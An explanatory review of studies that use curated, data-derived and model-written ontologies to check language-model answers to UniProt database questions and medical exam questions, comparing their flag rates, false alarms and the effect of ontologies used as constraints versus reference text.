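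The researchers compared the curated ontology, exactly as UniProt publishes it, with two cheaper kinds. A program derived one ontology from the database, treating a combination of classes and relations as allowed if it occurred at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from a summary of the database, for less than a dollar each. For three of these, the researchers replaced the names in the summary with meaningless ones so that the model could not easily recall UniProt's published ontology. They also tried a check without an ontology, in which the model that had given the answer judged it after rereading the question, the query and the results.

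| Check | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Derived from the data | 8.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Model-written, masked names (three) | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Model-written, real names, first | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Model-written, real names, second | 8.6 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Model-written, real names, third | 43.4 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
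| Model as judge | 40.3 | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| Flag if the query returns nothing | 2.5 | 0.1 | 24 |

A check that flagged answers at random would have a ratio of 1. To see what this means for a user, let w be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the check flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

cw / (cw + f(1 − w)).

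Of the answers the curated ontology flagged, 17.1% were wrong (0.189 × 0.155 / (0.189 × 0.155 + 0.168 × 0.845)). It flagged about 100 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Random flags would be right 15.5% of the time. The curated ontology's advantage is therefore 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so its flags may be no better than random.

Orzechowski and colleagues registered their main claims before running any test question, but the claims about checks concern artificial faults they introduced into correct queries. The comparisons on real answers, including the 1.6-point difference, are exploratory. The curated ontology also did worse in the registered tests, where its false-alarm rate on correct queries was 8.6 points higher than that of the data-derived ontology and 15.7 points higher than the average for the masked ontologies.

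Artificial faults are much easier to catch than real errors. A rule that flagged every query returning no results caught 79.2% of the artificial faults with no false alarms, while the curated ontology caught 60.1%. The same rule caught only 2.5% of models' real errors, because models seldom submit an empty result as their answer.

### What the models did with the flags

The model got one chance to change each flagged answer. The curated ontology's flags led models to fix 28 wrong answers and change 5 correct ones to wrong ones. Most flags were false alarms, but the net effect was positive because the models usually kept a correct answer when it was flagged.

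The model acting as judge caught twice as many errors as the curated ontology, with about as many false alarms. But when the models revised their answers in response to its flags, they fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. They abandoned about 18% of the correct answers that the judge had flagged, compared with 1% of those flagged by the curated ontology. The judge's reasons were about the question itself, which may have made them more persuasive than a message about a violated constraint.

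Two of the three ontologies that Opus had written from real names also did more harm than good. When the first one flagged correct answers, models changed about a quarter of them to wrong answers.

The content of the curated ontology's messages made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with "Please re-check your answer", the same flags led to about 20 fixes and one corrupted answer. The registered comparison found a difference of 0.2 points per flagged answer, with an interval from −3.2 to 3.1. Much of the benefit may come from asking the model again. The study reports no result for asking again about randomly chosen answers, which would settle this.

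Checking against the curated ontology caught 14.3 points fewer of the wrong answers from models that had that ontology in their prompt than from models that had the data-derived one. A model that has read the ontology presumably writes queries that conform to it, so the check can't catch its remaining errors.

### Where the false alarms come from

Two annotators examined 32 of the curated ontology's false alarms and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of these, the query used a term missing from the ontology, such as the population of Dublin. The other 11 came from the closed-world reading, as with Mary's birth date.

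The axioms that should give the most reliable flags didn't help. UniProt's ontology has seven statements that two classes are disjoint, meaning they share no members, and none led to a flag that another check hadn't already raised. Flags from axioms about which classes a relation can connect were right no more often than random flags. SNOMED CT has few or no disjointness statements, so this kind of check would have even less to work with there.

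Curated ontologies also contradict their own databases. UniProt's ontology declares that one relation takes floating-point numbers, but all 139 of its values are integers, which software treats as a different type. The ontology also allows only one value for certain other relations, but 82 entries and 3,859 citations have two. These are real errors, though none was among either annotator's agreed causes. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, leaves out four relations that the database uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. Rhea's ontology flagged 63.0% of Sonnet's correct answers.

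On a private database, the curated ontology wrongly flagged 56–73% of correct answers, depending on the model, partly because its terms differed from those in the data. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, the share rose to 70–85%, presumably because more of the ontology's constraints now applied to the data.

Drug allergy alerts in hospitals also rely on hand-built classes and have the same problem. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 alerts from one American hospital in 2023. In 90.3% of cases, the prescribed drug differed from the one on the patient's allergy list but belonged to the same class or a related group. For example, a recorded allergy to morphine can trigger an alert for codeine. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts, but not all of these were necessarily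 false alarms. They also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, and some probably did so out of habit. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the hospital recorded the allergy, which is better evidence of false alarms than the override rate.

### Why a change of meaning passes every check

Some of the artificial faults changed a query's meaning but kept its form, such as asking for the maximum instead of the minimum, or counting only distinct results instead of all of them. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of the 245 faults of this kind. One of the other model-written ontologies flagged 25.7% of them, but it also flagged 29.4% of correct queries, so its flags did not distinguish faulty queries from correct ones.

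The reason is that the ontology contains no information about what the user asked. Suppose a biologist wants the shortest protein in a family and the model's query returns the longest. The correct query and the model's query use the same class and relation, and both return a protein in the family with a valid length. Correcting or extending the ontology wouldn't help, because the query's only fault is that it answers a different question. The models acting as judges could read the question, and they caught all 41 of these faults that they assessed.

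The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. Checking structure alone could have caught almost none of them. The annotators agreed on the type of error in 41 cases. In 21, the query followed the wrong path through the database, as in the question about Dublin's founder, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope.

### Why the data-derived ontology looks so good

Two features of the study favour the data-derived ontology. It comes from the database the checks run on, so it can't flag any combination that occurs there at least five times. The researchers also used it to generate one type of fault by replacing a class, relation or item in a query with one of a different kind. Nearly all these replacements produced combinations that never occur in the data. The data-derived ontology caught 22.3 percentage points more of these faults than the curated one, but the difference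 came from the more distant replacements. For the closer ones, it was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

An ontology derived from a database also can't show that the database is wrong. If curators had entered the wrong type of value five times, the program would treat it as normal. The curated ontology at least records what its authors intended, so comparing it with the data reveals errors in one or the other.

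A low false-alarm rate can mean that a check hardly ever flags anything. Sonnet correctly answered only 11.8% of 170 human-written UniProt questions. The data-derived ontology flagged 0.8% of Sonnet's wrong answers, while the curated ontology flagged 34.3%. The curated ontology's flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags, but on similar questions about Rhea it did no better than chance. A check is easier to justify when the model is usually wrong, because there are few correct answers to flag by mistake.

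### SNOMED CT as reference text

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, used an ontology quite differently, and report much better results. GPT-5.5 worked through 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions as follows:

1. It wrote out its reasoning about the question without choosing an answer.
2. It used this reasoning to mark each option as true, false or unknown.
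3. If it marked an option as unknown, a program looked that option up in SNOMED CT and retrieved definitions and synonyms.
4. GPT-5.5 took a second look at all the options, with the SNOMED CT entries in the prompt.

The share of options it marked correctly rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. To test whether a second look alone explained the gain, the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 questions without SNOMED CT. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.0%, because one option out of 400 changed from wrong to right. They concluded that the ontology had caused the improvement.

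The paper's own figures support a smaller effect. GPT-5.5 marked only 95 options as unknown and got 64 of them right on the second look, which accounts for 1.6 points of the 4.2-point gain. The rest came from options with no SNOMED CT entry of their own, although an entry for one option might have helped with the others in the same question.

That explanation can't account for DeepSeek-R1's results, the other model's in the study. DeepSeek-R1 marked 14 options as unknown, which could affect at most 14 questions, or 56 options. But its score rose by 2.3 points, or about 92 options. Either the second look covered questions it was supposed to skip, or one of the figures is wrong. The prompt for the second look also showed all the options together and told the model that exactly one was correct, which makes the task easier. If the main test used this prompt on more questions than the test without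 SNOMED CT did, the difference between 0.2 and 4.2 points doesn't measure the value of the ontology.

Relevant entries also did not clearly help more than irrelevant ones. GPT-5.5 got 59 of 89 options right when the program had found a plausible entry, and 5 of 6 when it had found an irrelevant one or nothing. Six cases are too few to show that the entries were useless, but these results don't support the claim that they helped.

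*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) also used medical entries as reference text. In this system, a model plays a patient so that researchers can test medical chatbots, but the model tends to invent symptoms. A second copy of the model checks each reply against entries from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines SNOMED CT with many other vocabularies. The entries list details such as a drug's class, so the checking model can accept "my blood pressure pill" as a description of a drug in the patient's record. Invented symptoms fell from 24.2% without a check to 17.8% with a prompt-only check, and to 6.7% when the check used the entries. But the collection of entries also included the patient's own record, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from general medical knowledge.

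It is easy to overestimate how much an ontology contributes to such systems. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, retrained an older question-answering system with six different selections of UMLS data, and it answered 37.5–38.7% of medical exam questions correctly. It still scored 37.4% when they replaced the data with two meaningless placeholders, serine and ethanol. A second system did worse without the data, scoring 36.7% compared with 37.7–39.3% with it. The researchers also gave UMLS entries to newer language models, but only for questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The tests therefore left out any cases where an entry would turn a right answer into a wrong one, so they can't show whether the entries help overall.

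### Why the two uses give different results

The protein study used the ontology as a constraint, so if a relation is missing, the check flags every correct answer that uses it. The medical study used the ontology as reference text, and the model can still draw on what it learned in training when an entry is missing.

A language model can also disregard a retrieved entry that seems wrong. One medical question asked for the best X-ray view for finding a perforated organ, and one option was "left lateral". The program retrieved a SNOMED CT entry for a dental condition, "lateral openbite – left". GPT-5.5 wrote that the entry seemed wrong, ignored it and marked the option correctly. A program that applied the entry as a constraint could not have ignored it.

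The medical system also looked things up only when the model was unsure, so it should have left most correct answers alone. The protein study used the ontology to choose which answers the model had to reconsider, and most of those were already correct.

The two studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show how much the results depend on the way the ontology is used. But Orzechowski and colleagues also tried the curated UniProt ontology both ways on the same questions. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows the change in percentage points after the models acted on the check's flags.

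| Model | No ontology | Curated ontology in the prompt | Change from curated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7 | 93.8 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6 | 95.2 | +0.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4 | 86.5 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2 | 84.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8 | 79.7 | +0.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7 | 44.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 1.6 | 5.9 | −0.2 |

Using the ontology as reference text raised Gemma's accuracy by almost 29 points, probably because it showed the model which classes and relations it could use. It helped the strongest models little, and Haiku did slightly worse with it. Using the ontology as a constraint never changed accuracy by more than one point. The data-derived ontology worked better than the curated one as reference text too, by an average of 2.1 points over the seven models.

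Reference text gives no guarantee, though, because a model can disregard correct entries as well as wrong ones. A constraint gives the same result every time, and a person can trace each flag to a particular axiom. If a flag is a false alarm, an editor can keep it from recurring by correcting the axiom or adding the missing relation.
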